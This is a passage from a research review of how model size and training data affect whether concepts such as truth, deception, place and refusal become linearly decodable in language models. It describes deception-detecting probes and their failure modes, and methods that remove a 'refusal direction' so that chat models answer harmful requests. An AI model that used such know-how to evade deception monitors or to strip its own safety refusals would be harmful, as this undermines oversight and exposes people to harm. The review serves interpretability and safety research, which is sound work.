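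Plausibility could be a confound here, as it was for truth. Li and Kim retrained the probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that higher probability no longer indicated grammaticality. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, and only the smallest models had many probes that went from succeeding to failing. In a separate experiment with probes trained on individual BLiMP datasets, the number of parameters explained 59% of the differences in success rate between models. Other factors, such as training, must explain the rest, since Llama-3.1-8B had the highest success rate despite being smaller than several other models.

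### Two opposite results on deception

Two studies of deception probes seem to disagree on whether deception becomes decodable only above a certain model size. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) report near-chance accuracy for a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 70% to 80% for the 3B, 7B and 14B models. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.998 for Gemma 3 models at all four sizes tested (1B, 4B, 12B and 27B).

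The most likely explanation is that the two sets of labels measure different things. Boxo and colleagues took multiple-choice exam questions, cut each to two options, and asked the model to write a persuasive argument for one of them. They labelled arguments for the wrong option deceptive. The instructions differed only in which option to defend, so a probe could not succeed unless the activation contained some sign of which option was correct. The correct option can be hard to identify. For example, one question asks what a strategic alliance is, and the right option is a formal agreement to exchange resources, while the wrong one is a formal agreement to share knowledge.

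This makes the probe a kind of truth probe for difficult questions. If the 1.5B model doesn't represent the right answer, the probe has nothing to detect, even if the model has a direction for deliberate lying. A fairer comparison across sizes would include only questions that every model answers correctly when asked directly.

The smaller models also follow the instructions less well. An evaluator model classified 66.5% of the 1.5B model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14B model. But wrong labels alone probably can't explain a near-chance score. If 33.5% of the arguments labelled deceptive weren't, and both labels were equally common, a perfect detector would still agree with about 83% of the labels, the average of 100% and 66.5%. Boxo and colleagues also filtered out arguments that ignored the instructions.

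As with Llama 2 and its successors, training can matter as much as size. A 7B model that DeepSeek tuned for reasoning scored over 90%, clearly higher than both the ordinary 7B model and the 14B model.

Kumar instead used a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the question. The models answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give a false answer. Attention heads can carry information about the instruction to the final token of the answer, so a probe can score perfectly by detecting the instruction, whether or not the answer is false.

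Kumar's own check suggests that the probes detect something other than false answers. Between 29% and 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers contained the correct answer, so the model had apparently failed to lie. A probe for false answers should have trouble distinguishing these failed lies from honest answers. But the AUROC was 0.999 for failed lies and 0.998 for successful ones in the 4B model, and 0.998 and 1.000 in the 27B model. Some answers that contain the correct words may still be misleading, but hardly enough to explain such similar scores. Kumar calls the detected property the "deceptive prompt regime" and notes that it could also be something like an intention to deceive.

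A word-counting classifier that evidently wasn't given the system prompt had an AUROC of about 0.56 on the 1B model's answers and below 0.5 on those of the two largest models. Kumar infers that larger models encode deception in ways less visible in the text. But a classifier given the system prompt could reach an AUROC of 1 by detecting the instruction to lie. In Garg's terms, the floor would then equal the ceiling, leaving no headroom for the probe to recover.

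Both results can therefore be right. The instruction to lie may become linearly decodable at or below 1B parameters, while the correctness of an argument on a difficult question becomes decodable only in larger models. The two studies also used different model families, so running both datasets on one family would test this explanation better.

### Transfer between kinds of deception

Kumar built two more datasets, one in which models deceive while playing a character and one in which their answers contradict what they seem to believe. The table shows the AUROC of probes trained on one kind of deception and tested on another.

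| Trained on | Tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Role play | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Instructed lies | Contradicted beliefs | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Role play | Instructed lies | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Role play | Contradicted beliefs | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | Instructed lies | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
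| Contradicted beliefs | Role play | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Each probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on its own kind of deception, so these concepts are linearly decodable at every size, but the probes mostly fail to transfer to other kinds. Kumar concludes that the kinds of deception become more separate as models grow. The table supports this only weakly, since the average transfer AUROC is 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.42 for the four sizes. A follow-up meant to repeat the measurement gives averages of 0.71 at 12B and 0.60 at 27B, so the exact values are uncertain. An AUROC of 0.15 means that the probe mostly ranks examples in reverse order, as truth probes do on negated statements, so it doesn't show that two concepts are unrelated.

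Different kinds of deception may not share a common linear direction. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that models probably use separate mechanisms for different kinds of simple deception. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) likewise recommends specialised probes over a universal detector. If the mechanisms are separate, each kind of deception could become linearly decodable at a different model size.

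Kumar also gives a less convincing argument against a single direction. A probe restricted to the first principal component of the activations scored only 0.61 to 0.80 on instructed lies, but an ordinary linear probe, which also uses a single direction, scored at least 0.998. The difference shows that the linear probe's direction isn't the one along which activations vary most.

### Changes of style at 27B

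Kumar next tested whether the probes for instructed lies still worked when the system prompt also specified a style, such as that of a pirate, a small child or a robot. The probes were trained only on plain answers. Averaged over eight styles, the AUROC was 0.65 at 1B, 0.76 at 4B, 0.61 at 12B and 0.49 at 27B, so the largest model scored lowest on styled answers despite having scored highest on plain ones.

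Kumar's explanation is that the probes relied on small differences in style between honest and deceptive answers. Larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which removes these differences. To test whether better training data would help, Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four. The table shows the average AUROC on those other four styles.

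| Model | Plain training, first experiment | Plain training, second experiment | Varied training, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

When trained on varied data, the probes worked equally well at both sizes. Kumar therefore attributes the failure at 27B to narrow training data, not size. But most of the improvement at 27B came before the new data were added. The first experiment used layer 27 of this model and the second used layer 34, so the choice of layer may have mattered more than the training data. The 4B model's score also rose between the experiments, although Kumar reports no change of layer there, so the experiments may have differed in other ways.

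It is also unclear what the probes detect, even with varied training. The styled prompts still instructed the model to answer either honestly or falsely, so a more robust probe could just be better at recognising this instruction. Kumar considers that explanation more likely. To rule it out, researchers would need examples of models that deceive without being instructed to.

### Place, time and difficulty

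Linear probes for concepts that vary along a scale, such as latitude or date, mostly improve steadily as models get larger. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave models the names of places, people and works, and trained linear probes to predict each one's location or date. The table shows the probes' R² for the three sizes of Llama 2.

| What the probe predicts | 7B | 13B | 70B |
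|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Publication date of news headlines | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

All six scores rise with each increase in size, and none shows a floor in this range. New York City comes closest, but Garg's spelling classifier roughly matched or beat those scores. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones and sometimes worse, so there is no sign that the smaller models store this information in a nonlinear form.

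Gurnee and Tegmark also ran the experiment on Pythia models from 160M to 6.9B. Scores again improved with size but were far lower than for Llama 2, even though the largest Pythia model they tested is about as big as the smallest Llama 2. They suspect the gap comes from training data, since Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

Model size didn't help the probes generalize to new countries. Each test left one country out of the probes' training data. The error for each place in that country was the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. This error averaged 17% in the 7B model and 16% in the 70B model, compared with 7% in both when the training data included the country. Random predictions would give 50%. The probes usually placed the missing country in roughly the right direction but at the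 wrong distance.

Problem difficulty improves even more slowly with size. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, probed 60 models for the difficulty of mathematics competition problems, as measured by how often people solve them. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty rose from 0.82 to 0.89 with size. They fitted the formula

1 − ρ = C·N^(−α)

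where ρ is the correlation, N is the number of parameters and C is a constant. For these problems α was 0.045, so multiplying the number of parameters by ten reduces the distance from a perfect score by only about 10%. The fit was loose, with size explaining 40% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. Even the lowest scores were high, so any floor must lie at sizes smaller than those tested. Lugoloobi and Russell also reported the best result over all layers and several token positions, which favours models with more layers.

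The source of the labels mattered more than model size. The best correlation was only 0.58 for school mathematics problems whose difficulty ratings were based on how often language models solved them. A tenfold increase in parameters reduced the distance from a perfect score by less than 5%. The problems were also different, so the labels may not account for the whole difference. But a researcher who used only these ratings could have concluded that language models represent difficulty poorly at any size.

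Steering a 1.5B mathematics model along the difficulty direction towards "easy" improved its accuracy on a standard set of problems, partly by stopping it from repeating the same word until it reached its output limit. The direction can therefore affect behaviour at this size, but this doesn't show that the model uses it to judge difficulty.

### Neurons that appear and split

All these probes can combine every entry of an activation. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) set a harder test by limiting each probe to a few neurons, sometimes only one. They tested seven Pythia models, from 70M to 6.9B parameters, for more than 100 features, such as a text's language, a word's part of speech and a person's occupation.

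On average, larger models represented a feature with fewer neurons, but the effect of size varied by feature. Some features gained a dedicated neuron only in larger models. Many hardly changed with size or appeared and disappeared without a clear pattern. Others split, so that several neurons for narrower features in a larger model replaced one neuron for a broad feature in a small model.

A concept can seem to disappear as models grow if its feature splits across several neurons. Suppose a small model has a neuron for French text, and a larger one has separate neurons for French nouns and French verbs. A probe limited to one neuron would detect French less accurately in the larger model, but a linear probe could add the two neurons' activations and do as well as before. Conversely, a feature that gains its own neuron at a certain size may have been linearly decodable at smaller sizes from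 a combination of several neurons.

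## Refusal directions in chat models of different sizes

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. This training comes after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Models learn most of the concepts in the studies so far during pretraining, so refusal lets us test whether a concept that developers teach deliberately also becomes linearly decodable only in larger models.

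### One direction from 1.8B to 72B

A refusal direction is a chat model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one in 13 chat models: Qwen at 1.8B, 7B, 14B and 72B, Yi at 6B and 34B, Gemma at 2B and 7B, Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B, and Llama 3 at 8B and 70B. They computed many candidates for each model and kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing little else. They did not select candidates by how well they classified requests.

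Removing the direction from the activations made the models refuse new harmful requests much less often, and adding it made them refuse new harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

The intervention test succeeded at every size tested, which is good evidence against the refusal direction appearing only in large models. If there is a minimum size, it is at most 1.8B parameters for Qwen and 2B for Gemma. The test also succeeded on Llama 2 7B, although truth probes on the same model failed to transfer to negated statements.

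The direction's influence doesn't grow steadily with size either. The table shows how often six of the models complied with harmful requests after the researchers removed the direction, with and without each model's default system prompt.

| Model | With system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
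| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

As Llama 2 grows, the effect shrinks to a fifth with the system prompt but declines much less without it. Qwen shows no clear trend in either column. Someone who tested only Llama 2 with its default prompt could conclude that larger models depend less on the refusal direction, when much of the difference comes from how they respond to the system prompt.

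*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) also reports a decline with size. The researchers added or subtracted a steering vector at one layer at a time and fitted this curve to the largest effect in each model:

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

If x is the number of parameters in billions, the curve gives 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B. It has three constants and is based on only three models, so it would fit almost any decline that levels off. The researchers suspect that the additional computation in larger models masks the vector's effect. Arditi and colleagues could make the 70B model refuse harmless requests, so a weaker response doesn't mean that the direction is missing.

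### Below 1B, and before chat tuning

At least one study, *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), found that a refusal direction controls refusal in a chat model with fewer than a billion parameters, Qwen 1.5 0.5B. If refusal directions appear only above a certain size in that family, that size is below half a billion parameters. Tests on small models need a random-direction control, because *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing random directions also weakened refusal in Qwen3 1.7B but not in the 8B and 14B models.

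Kissane and colleagues focused on base models, which have had no chat tuning. The base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests. In the Qwen and Gemma base models, directions from the chat versions could be used both to cause and to prevent refusals. Chat tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism that these models already had.

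One possible reason base models refuse harmful requests is that recent pretraining data contain refusals written by chatbots. Nearly all of LLaMA 1's pretraining data predate ChatGPT, yet its base model refused about half of the harmful requests. A comment under the post reports a refusal rate of 13% for Pythia-12B, which had no chat tuning either. Some refusal therefore seems to come from ordinary text, but the rates depend heavily on the prompt.

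LLaMA 1 7B also responded differently to interventions. Adding a refusal direction made the base model refuse, often by claiming not to understand the request, but removing the direction did not stop its refusals. Removal did work in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, so the cause can't be that LLaMA 1 7B was too small. Kissane and colleagues can't tell whether it is the lack of chatbot text in the training data, LLaMA 1's weaker abilities or its older training methods.

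The toy model of superposition suggests that refusal should become linearly decodable at a relatively small model size, because chat tuning makes it very important to distinguish requests to refuse from requests to answer. Unlike the truth of a statement, this distinction is also easy to compute when a harmful request contains words that rarely occur in harmless ones.

### Refusal cones

Changing one direction can be enough to control refusal, but other directions may work as well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimising their effects instead of averaging activations. Adding more of a direction had to steadily raise the probability of refusal, and removing it had to stop refusals of harmful requests without changing the answers to harmless ones.

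They then looked for whole sets of such directions, which they call cones. A cone of dimension N contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

where b₁ to b_N are at right angles to one another and the λs are zero or positive, but not all zero. A two-dimensional cone is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows. Negative values are excluded because pushing against one of the arrows would weaken refusal. Finding a cone is harder than finding N separate refusal directions, because every mixture of them must control refusal too.

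To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 random directions from it and measured how well removing each one prevented refusals. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the least effective directions in a cone weakened as its dimension increased, and they weakened faster in smaller models. Larger models therefore "appear to support" cones of higher dimension.

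Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that wider activations have room for more refusal directions. Activations have 1,536 dimensions in the 1.5B model and 5,120 in the 14B model. But five perpendicular directions fit easily into 1,536 dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions can't be the whole explanation. Interference may matter more, since a refusal direction must also leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. Random directions overlap less in the wider model, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.014, compared with 0.026 in the narrower one. The models also differ in depth and ability.

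The decline is also gradual, so the result depends on the threshold for success. If we required a five-dimensional cone in which nearly every direction works well, refusal might appear to emerge at a size between 1.5B and 14B parameters, even though a single refusal direction works in much smaller models.

A simple threshold could explain why removing any one of several directions can stop a refusal. Suppose that a model refuses when its activations along three directions total more than 2.5, and that a harmful request contributes 1 along each. Removing any one direction lowers the total to 2, so the model no longer refuses. Adding 3 along any one of them makes it refuse a harmless request. Each direction passes the intervention test, although it carries only a third of the signal.

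Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one refusal direction weakened a second one in later layers, even though the two were perpendicular. They therefore searched for directions that stayed equally strong when they removed the others, and found several, though each new one had less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together reduced refusal further. This suggests that even a 2B model has more than one refusal mechanism.

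### Different kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline requests that are harmless but impossible or unclear. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The kinds included refusals to help with crimes, write hate speech, answer incomplete questions and do things a language model can't do. In Gemma, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and the safety-related directions were more similar to each other than to the rest.

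Adding almost any of these directions made the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals. One direction produced short expressions of confusion, and another produced warnings about illegal acts. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act like a single control for refusal. In their main comparison, however, most refusal rates were close to 100%, which leaves little room for differences between directions. The direction for incomplete questions also didn't increase refusals in Qwen, whose refusal rate stayed at 50% for harmful requests and fell from 50% to 47% for harmless ones.

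Joad and colleagues report that removing the main safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the impossible or unclear requests. On a pooled set of harmful requests, removing the same direction stopped only 2% to 14% of refusals, depending on the model. This is hard to reconcile with the first result. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 70% to 87%.

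A mixed direction covers more kinds of refusal because it averages their separate directions. If 11 directions have equal lengths and each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5, their average has a similarity of 6/√66, or about 0.74, with each of them. Averaging partly cancels the parts that differ between kinds of refusal, as in truth probes trained on both plain and negated statements. Using a sparse autoencoder, Joad and colleagues likewise found a small set of features common to all 11 kinds and many others specific to one or a few.

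Each kind of refusal could become linearly decodable at a different model size, but results from 7B to 9B models can't establish this. In *Refusal Steering* (2025), steering against political refusals weakened safety refusals much more in 4B models than in an 80B model, which suggests that the 4B models merge kinds of refusal that the 80B model represents separately.

### Harmful requests and the decision to refuse

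Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the labels "harmful" and "about to refuse" nearly coincide. A probe that seems to detect refusal in a small model may therefore only be detecting a dangerous topic. Probes for truth have a similar problem with plausibility, but here researchers can separate the two properties by using cases where the model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

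*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates harmfulness from refusal in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B by using harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, such as "how to kill the lights in my room?". At the last token of the request, activations for accepted harmful requests were on average closer to those for other harmful requests. At the last token before the reply, they were closer to those for other accepted requests. Activations for refused harmless requests were on average closer to those for other harmless requests at the earlier token and to those for other refused requests at the later one. The earlier token's activations therefore seem to encode mainly harmfulness, and the later token's mainly refusal.

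In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions from these two tokens had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. But both could cause refusals. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at its best layer made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction at its best layer made it refuse 100%. The refusal rate alone therefore can't show which concept a direction represents.

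To tell the harmfulness and refusal directions apart, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of a request. The evidence that the refusal direction doesn't is weaker, because "No" is also a typical way to refuse. If adding the refusal direction makes the word "No" more likely, that could hide a change in judgement.

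Zhao and colleagues also used the harmfulness reading as a monitor. It correctly classified 79% to 100% of the harmless requests that the models had refused. Of the harmful requests that the models had accepted, it correctly classified 94% in Llama 2 but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen 2. Harmfulness and refusal are therefore easiest to separate in Llama 2 7B, the model that did worst on truth, although each model was tested on its own mistakes.

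Other studies find a similar separation. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge at certain layers in models from five families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that, in a multilingual model, the harmfulness direction and the change that accompanies refusal have a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 at every layer.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) repeated the question about harm and found that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 14B. It reversed 23% of those from Llama 3.1 8B at first, but none in a stricter test that included random directions as a control. The effect was larger in the larger model, but the two models come from different families, so this isn't evidence that the effect first appears between 8B and 14B.

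In a much smaller model, too, the directions that best detect refusal can differ from those that most affect it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined how Qwen3-1.7B declines questions about events after its training data end. Directions found from the activations had cosine similarities of 0.09 to 0.27 with directions chosen for their effect on the output, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. One probe separated refusals from other answers as well as any direction did, yet had the least effect when used to intervene. Researchers who compared model sizes using only this probe could miss a refusal mechanism that the small model already has.

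## The part played by training data and training time

Refusal directions work even in models with half a billion parameters, probably because chat tuning makes them so useful. A model learns most other concepts only if its pretraining text makes them worth representing and it sees enough of that text. Developers often train larger models on more text, and larger models tend to learn more from each token. A small model may therefore lack a concept because it hasn't learned enough yet, rather than because it has too few parameters.

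Training every size on the same amount of text removes only part of this problem. Suppose a concept becomes linearly decodable in a 7B model after 1 trillion tokens and in a 1B model after 5 trillion. At 2 trillion tokens, the concept would be decodable only in the 7B model and would seem to require a size above 1B. At 6 trillion, it would be decodable in both.

### Why tracking truth improves predictions

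Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, ask why a network that only predicts text would represent truth. They assume that true statements tend to appear near true statements, and false ones near false ones. A text that claims the moon landing was a hoax, for example, is more likely to go on to claim that the Earth is flat. A network that represents the first claim as false can use this to predict the second.

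A test of the idea used artificial data in which true and false text did not differ in style or topic. Each sequence has four tokens: a subject x and its attribute y, followed by another subject x′ and its attribute y′, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ; otherwise, both are random.

Suppose that a network has memorised all the correct pairs and now has to predict y′. If it ignores whether y was correct, the best it can do is to give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the rest evenly over the others. If it checks y, it can predict the correct attribute with certainty in true sequences and give every attribute the same probability in false ones. When there are many possible attributes, checking lowers the average loss on y′ by

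H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits.

| Share of true sequences, ρ | Loss saved by tracking truth |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 80% | 0.72 bits |
| 99% | 0.081 bits |
| 99.9% | 0.011 bits |

How much a network gains from representing truth depends on its training data. Two networks of the same size could gain different amounts from a truth direction just because one was trained on more false text.

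### How a single layer separates true from false

Ravfogel and colleagues show that one layer is enough. In the simplest version of their network, the activation has separate entries for each token as an input and as a prediction. The layer combines information from the tokens so far, then normalises the result by rescaling it to a fixed length. During training, the layer learns how much to add for each token.

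| Token | Change to input entries | Change to prediction entries |
|---|---|---|
| France | −France | +Paris |
| Paris | +France | −Paris |
| Rome | +Italy | −Rome |

The changes all cancel for "France Paris" if they are equally large, but four remain for "France Rome". In effect, the layer compares the stored attribute with the one from the latest input.

The leftover changes make the activation longer after a false statement, but they affect different entries for different statements, so a linear probe can't detect them all. Normalisation solves this problem by dividing every entry by the activation's length. Suppose the activation also has an entry of 1 for the current token and another for its position in the sequence. After a true statement nothing else remains, so the length is √2 and normalisation turns the position entry into 1/√2, or 0.71. After a false statement there are four more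 entries of +1 or −1, so the length is √6 and the position entry becomes 0.41. A probe can separate true from false statements by checking whether this entry is above, say, 0.56.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe can separate true from false statements in this simplified network without normalisation. Truth becomes linearly decodable immediately after normalisation, with no increase in width. Normalisation also makes the network's predictions more confident after true statements, because it enlarges the remaining entries of a short activation vector.

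### Facts first, truth later

In their main experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues trained all parts of a one-layer network of width 256 on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with 99% of sequences true. The network learned the facts within the first 1,000 batches, after which it predicted the right attribute in over 99% of true sequences. It gave the memorised attribute just as high a probability in false sequences, where that attribute was almost always wrong.

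Truth became linearly decodable only after about 7,500 batches, when the network had trained on nearly a million sequences, about 9,600 of them false. The change was abrupt, and the network's confidence in false sequences began to fall at around the same time. Someone who probed the network at batch 5,000 would have found no linear truth direction, even though the network had learned every fact, and might have concluded that it was too small when it only needed more training.

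Truth took longer to become decodable when false sequences were rarer. It still became decodable when they made up only 0.1% of the data, but never when all sequences were true. Network width mattered less. Across different numbers of facts to memorise, truth was decodable at the end of training at every width tested except the smallest, 32. That might not be a fixed limit, since the narrowest network could have needed more than the 50,000 batches it received.

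They also trained small transformers with up to nine layers on pairs of English sentences that were either both true or both false. These networks again memorised the facts first and developed a linear truth encoding later. But each network saw only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment tests whether truth can be decoded linearly within that kind of fact, not whether the encoding transfers to other kinds.

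*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* describes a similar order in ordinary language models. Their memorisation of short word sequences peaks in one phase of pretraining, and their accuracy on factual questions improves greatly in a later phase. The parallel is loose because memorising phrases is different from memorising facts.

### Checks on real text and a pretrained model

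To test whether false statements cluster in real text, Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles with labels for whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events were labelled "certainly false". Two events from the same article were both false in 0.09% of cases, about twice the 0.044% expected if they were independent. However, the labels describe events, not statements. In "the talks did not take place", the event counts as false although the sentence may be true. The clustering could therefore reflect articles about things that didn't happen, so it only weakly supports the assumption that false statements cluster.

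The evidence from Llama 3 8B is more direct. When the model completed a sentence about which language someone speaks, the correct answer was about 4.6 times less likely after false sentences than after true ones. A linear probe separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers. When Ravfogel and colleagues added three times the difference in means at layer 11, the correct answer tended to become more likely, even after false sentences.

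Llama 3 8B behaved as the hypothesis predicts in these tests, but a model could also become less accurate after false sentences just by imitating them. The tests also used a single, fully trained model, so they can't show that clusters of false text produced its truth direction. Ravfogel and colleagues consider their toy network a proof of concept and expect that other mechanisms can also produce truth directions.

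### How often a model has to see a fact

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured how much text a model needs before it represents a factual relation linearly. A relation connects subjects to objects, as "plays the instrument" connects Miles Davis to the trumpet. The model reaches the object through many nonlinear layers, but for some relations a single linear map approximates the whole calculation:

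o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the activation for the subject in a middle layer, and o is the final activation, from which the model predicts the object. Merullo and colleagues estimated W and b from eight examples of each relation, based on how the model's output changes when s changes slightly.

This is a stricter requirement than success with a linear probe, because the map has to imitate what the model does with the activation. They tested it with interventions, such as using the map to change the activation for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar". They scored each relation by how often such changes worked and treated a score above 0.9 as almost perfectly linear.

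They then counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the roughly 2 trillion tokens of training text for the OLMo models. They repeated the intervention test at eight points in training, the earliest after 41 billion tokens. In the 7B model, the scores correlated with the number of co-occurrences at 0.82. The table shows the average number of co-occurrences above which relations consistently had a linear map.

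| Model | Training text | Co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Dolma | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J 6B | The Pile | About 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | Dolma | About 4,000 |

The smaller OLMo model needed about four times as many co-occurrences as the larger one. GPT-J needed twice as many as OLMo 7B despite being almost the same size. Merullo and colleagues counted the co-occurrences for GPT-J in whole documents instead of training sequences, but counting that way in OLMo's data raised the totals by only about 6%.

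Within each OLMo model, the co-occurrence threshold was about the same throughout training. If a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together often enough in the first 41 billion tokens, the linear map had usually formed by then. Longer training mattered mainly because the facts appeared more often in the data the model had processed.

A model can recall facts that a linear map doesn't capture. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but its intervention score for this relation was only 0.44. The stars and their constellations had appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. The model must have recalled many of these facts in a way that one linear map can't capture. A small model could similarly answer questions correctly without having a direction that researchers can find.

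These results are correlations. Merullo and colleagues point out that they couldn't afford to retrain the models on data with different frequencies, so another property of common relations might explain the linear maps. The correlation fell to 0.42 for relations based on common sense, such as the colour of a fruit's skin, perhaps because counting how often two words appear together is a poor measure of how often a text expresses the idea. There is no obvious pair of words to count for truth.

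### How more text can move an onset

If the thresholds reflect cause and effect, the onset of a linear code depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. Suppose that the pairs in a relation appear together an average of 500 times per trillion tokens, and that the number of co-occurrences needed falls as a power law in model size, from 4,000 at 1B parameters to 1,000 at 7B. The onset would then change as follows.

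| Training text | Average co-occurrences | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion tokens | 1,000 | 7B |
| 4 trillion tokens | 2,000 | 2.6B |
| 8 trillion tokens | 4,000 | 1B |

Two models can't establish the shape of this curve, so the middle row is only an illustration. But whatever the shape, a threshold of 7B in one family could be 1B in a family trained on four times as much text, or on text that mentions the facts four times as often. This may partly explain why truth probes transferred better in Llama 3.1 8B than in Llama 2 7B, since Llama 3.1 was trained on far more text.

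Model size still seems to matter when models are trained on the same text. In the Pythia family, where this is the case, only models with at least 1B parameters passed the binding test. More training text might eventually have helped the smaller ones.

### Structure that small models may lose

The studies of truth and factual relations describe structure that appears during training. Xu reported in May 2026 that small models can also lose structure, in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*. Xu measured whether the distances between activations reflect the directions used by the language-model head, which Xu calls the unembedding, more than they reflect random directions. If they do, activations that are far apart tend to lead to different predictions.

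The middle layers of all seven Pythia models, from 70M to 6.9B, had this structure. In models with a width of 1,024 or less, the structure gradually disappeared from the late layers during training, even as the models' predictions kept improving. Models with a width of 2,048 or more kept it there. The boundary therefore lies between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, as it does for binding.

Xu traced the loss of structure to a few dominant directions that had rotated away from those the unembedding uses. Removing the dominant directions restored the structure, so the small models still contained it. A linear probe might still work, since it can give these directions little weight, but a concept could seem to vanish from plots of principal components.

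Small size may not be the cause of the loss. The Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 4,300 per parameter for the 70M model but only 43 for the 6.9B model. The larger model would need about 30 trillion tokens to reach the same ratio, and it might also lose the structure by then.

Xu later revised the paper and changed its subject. The main text of the November 2026 version, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, doesn't repeat the claim about size and training. Xu instead examines ten fully trained models with 70M to 8B parameters and finds that changes in the directions the unembedding amplifies least alter the predictions several times as much, on average, as random changes of the same length. Xu concludes that comparing activations by distance can miss differences that matter for prediction. The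 earlier result relied on such comparisons, so it needs confirmation by another method.

Other measurements also give little reason to expect a fixed boundary at a width between 1,024 and 2,048. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) finds that training settings such as batch size affect how many directions the unembedding effectively uses. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) examined how closely distances between activations resemble distances on a branching tree. Model size alone predicted this only weakly, and the combination of model family, subject matter and layer mattered more.

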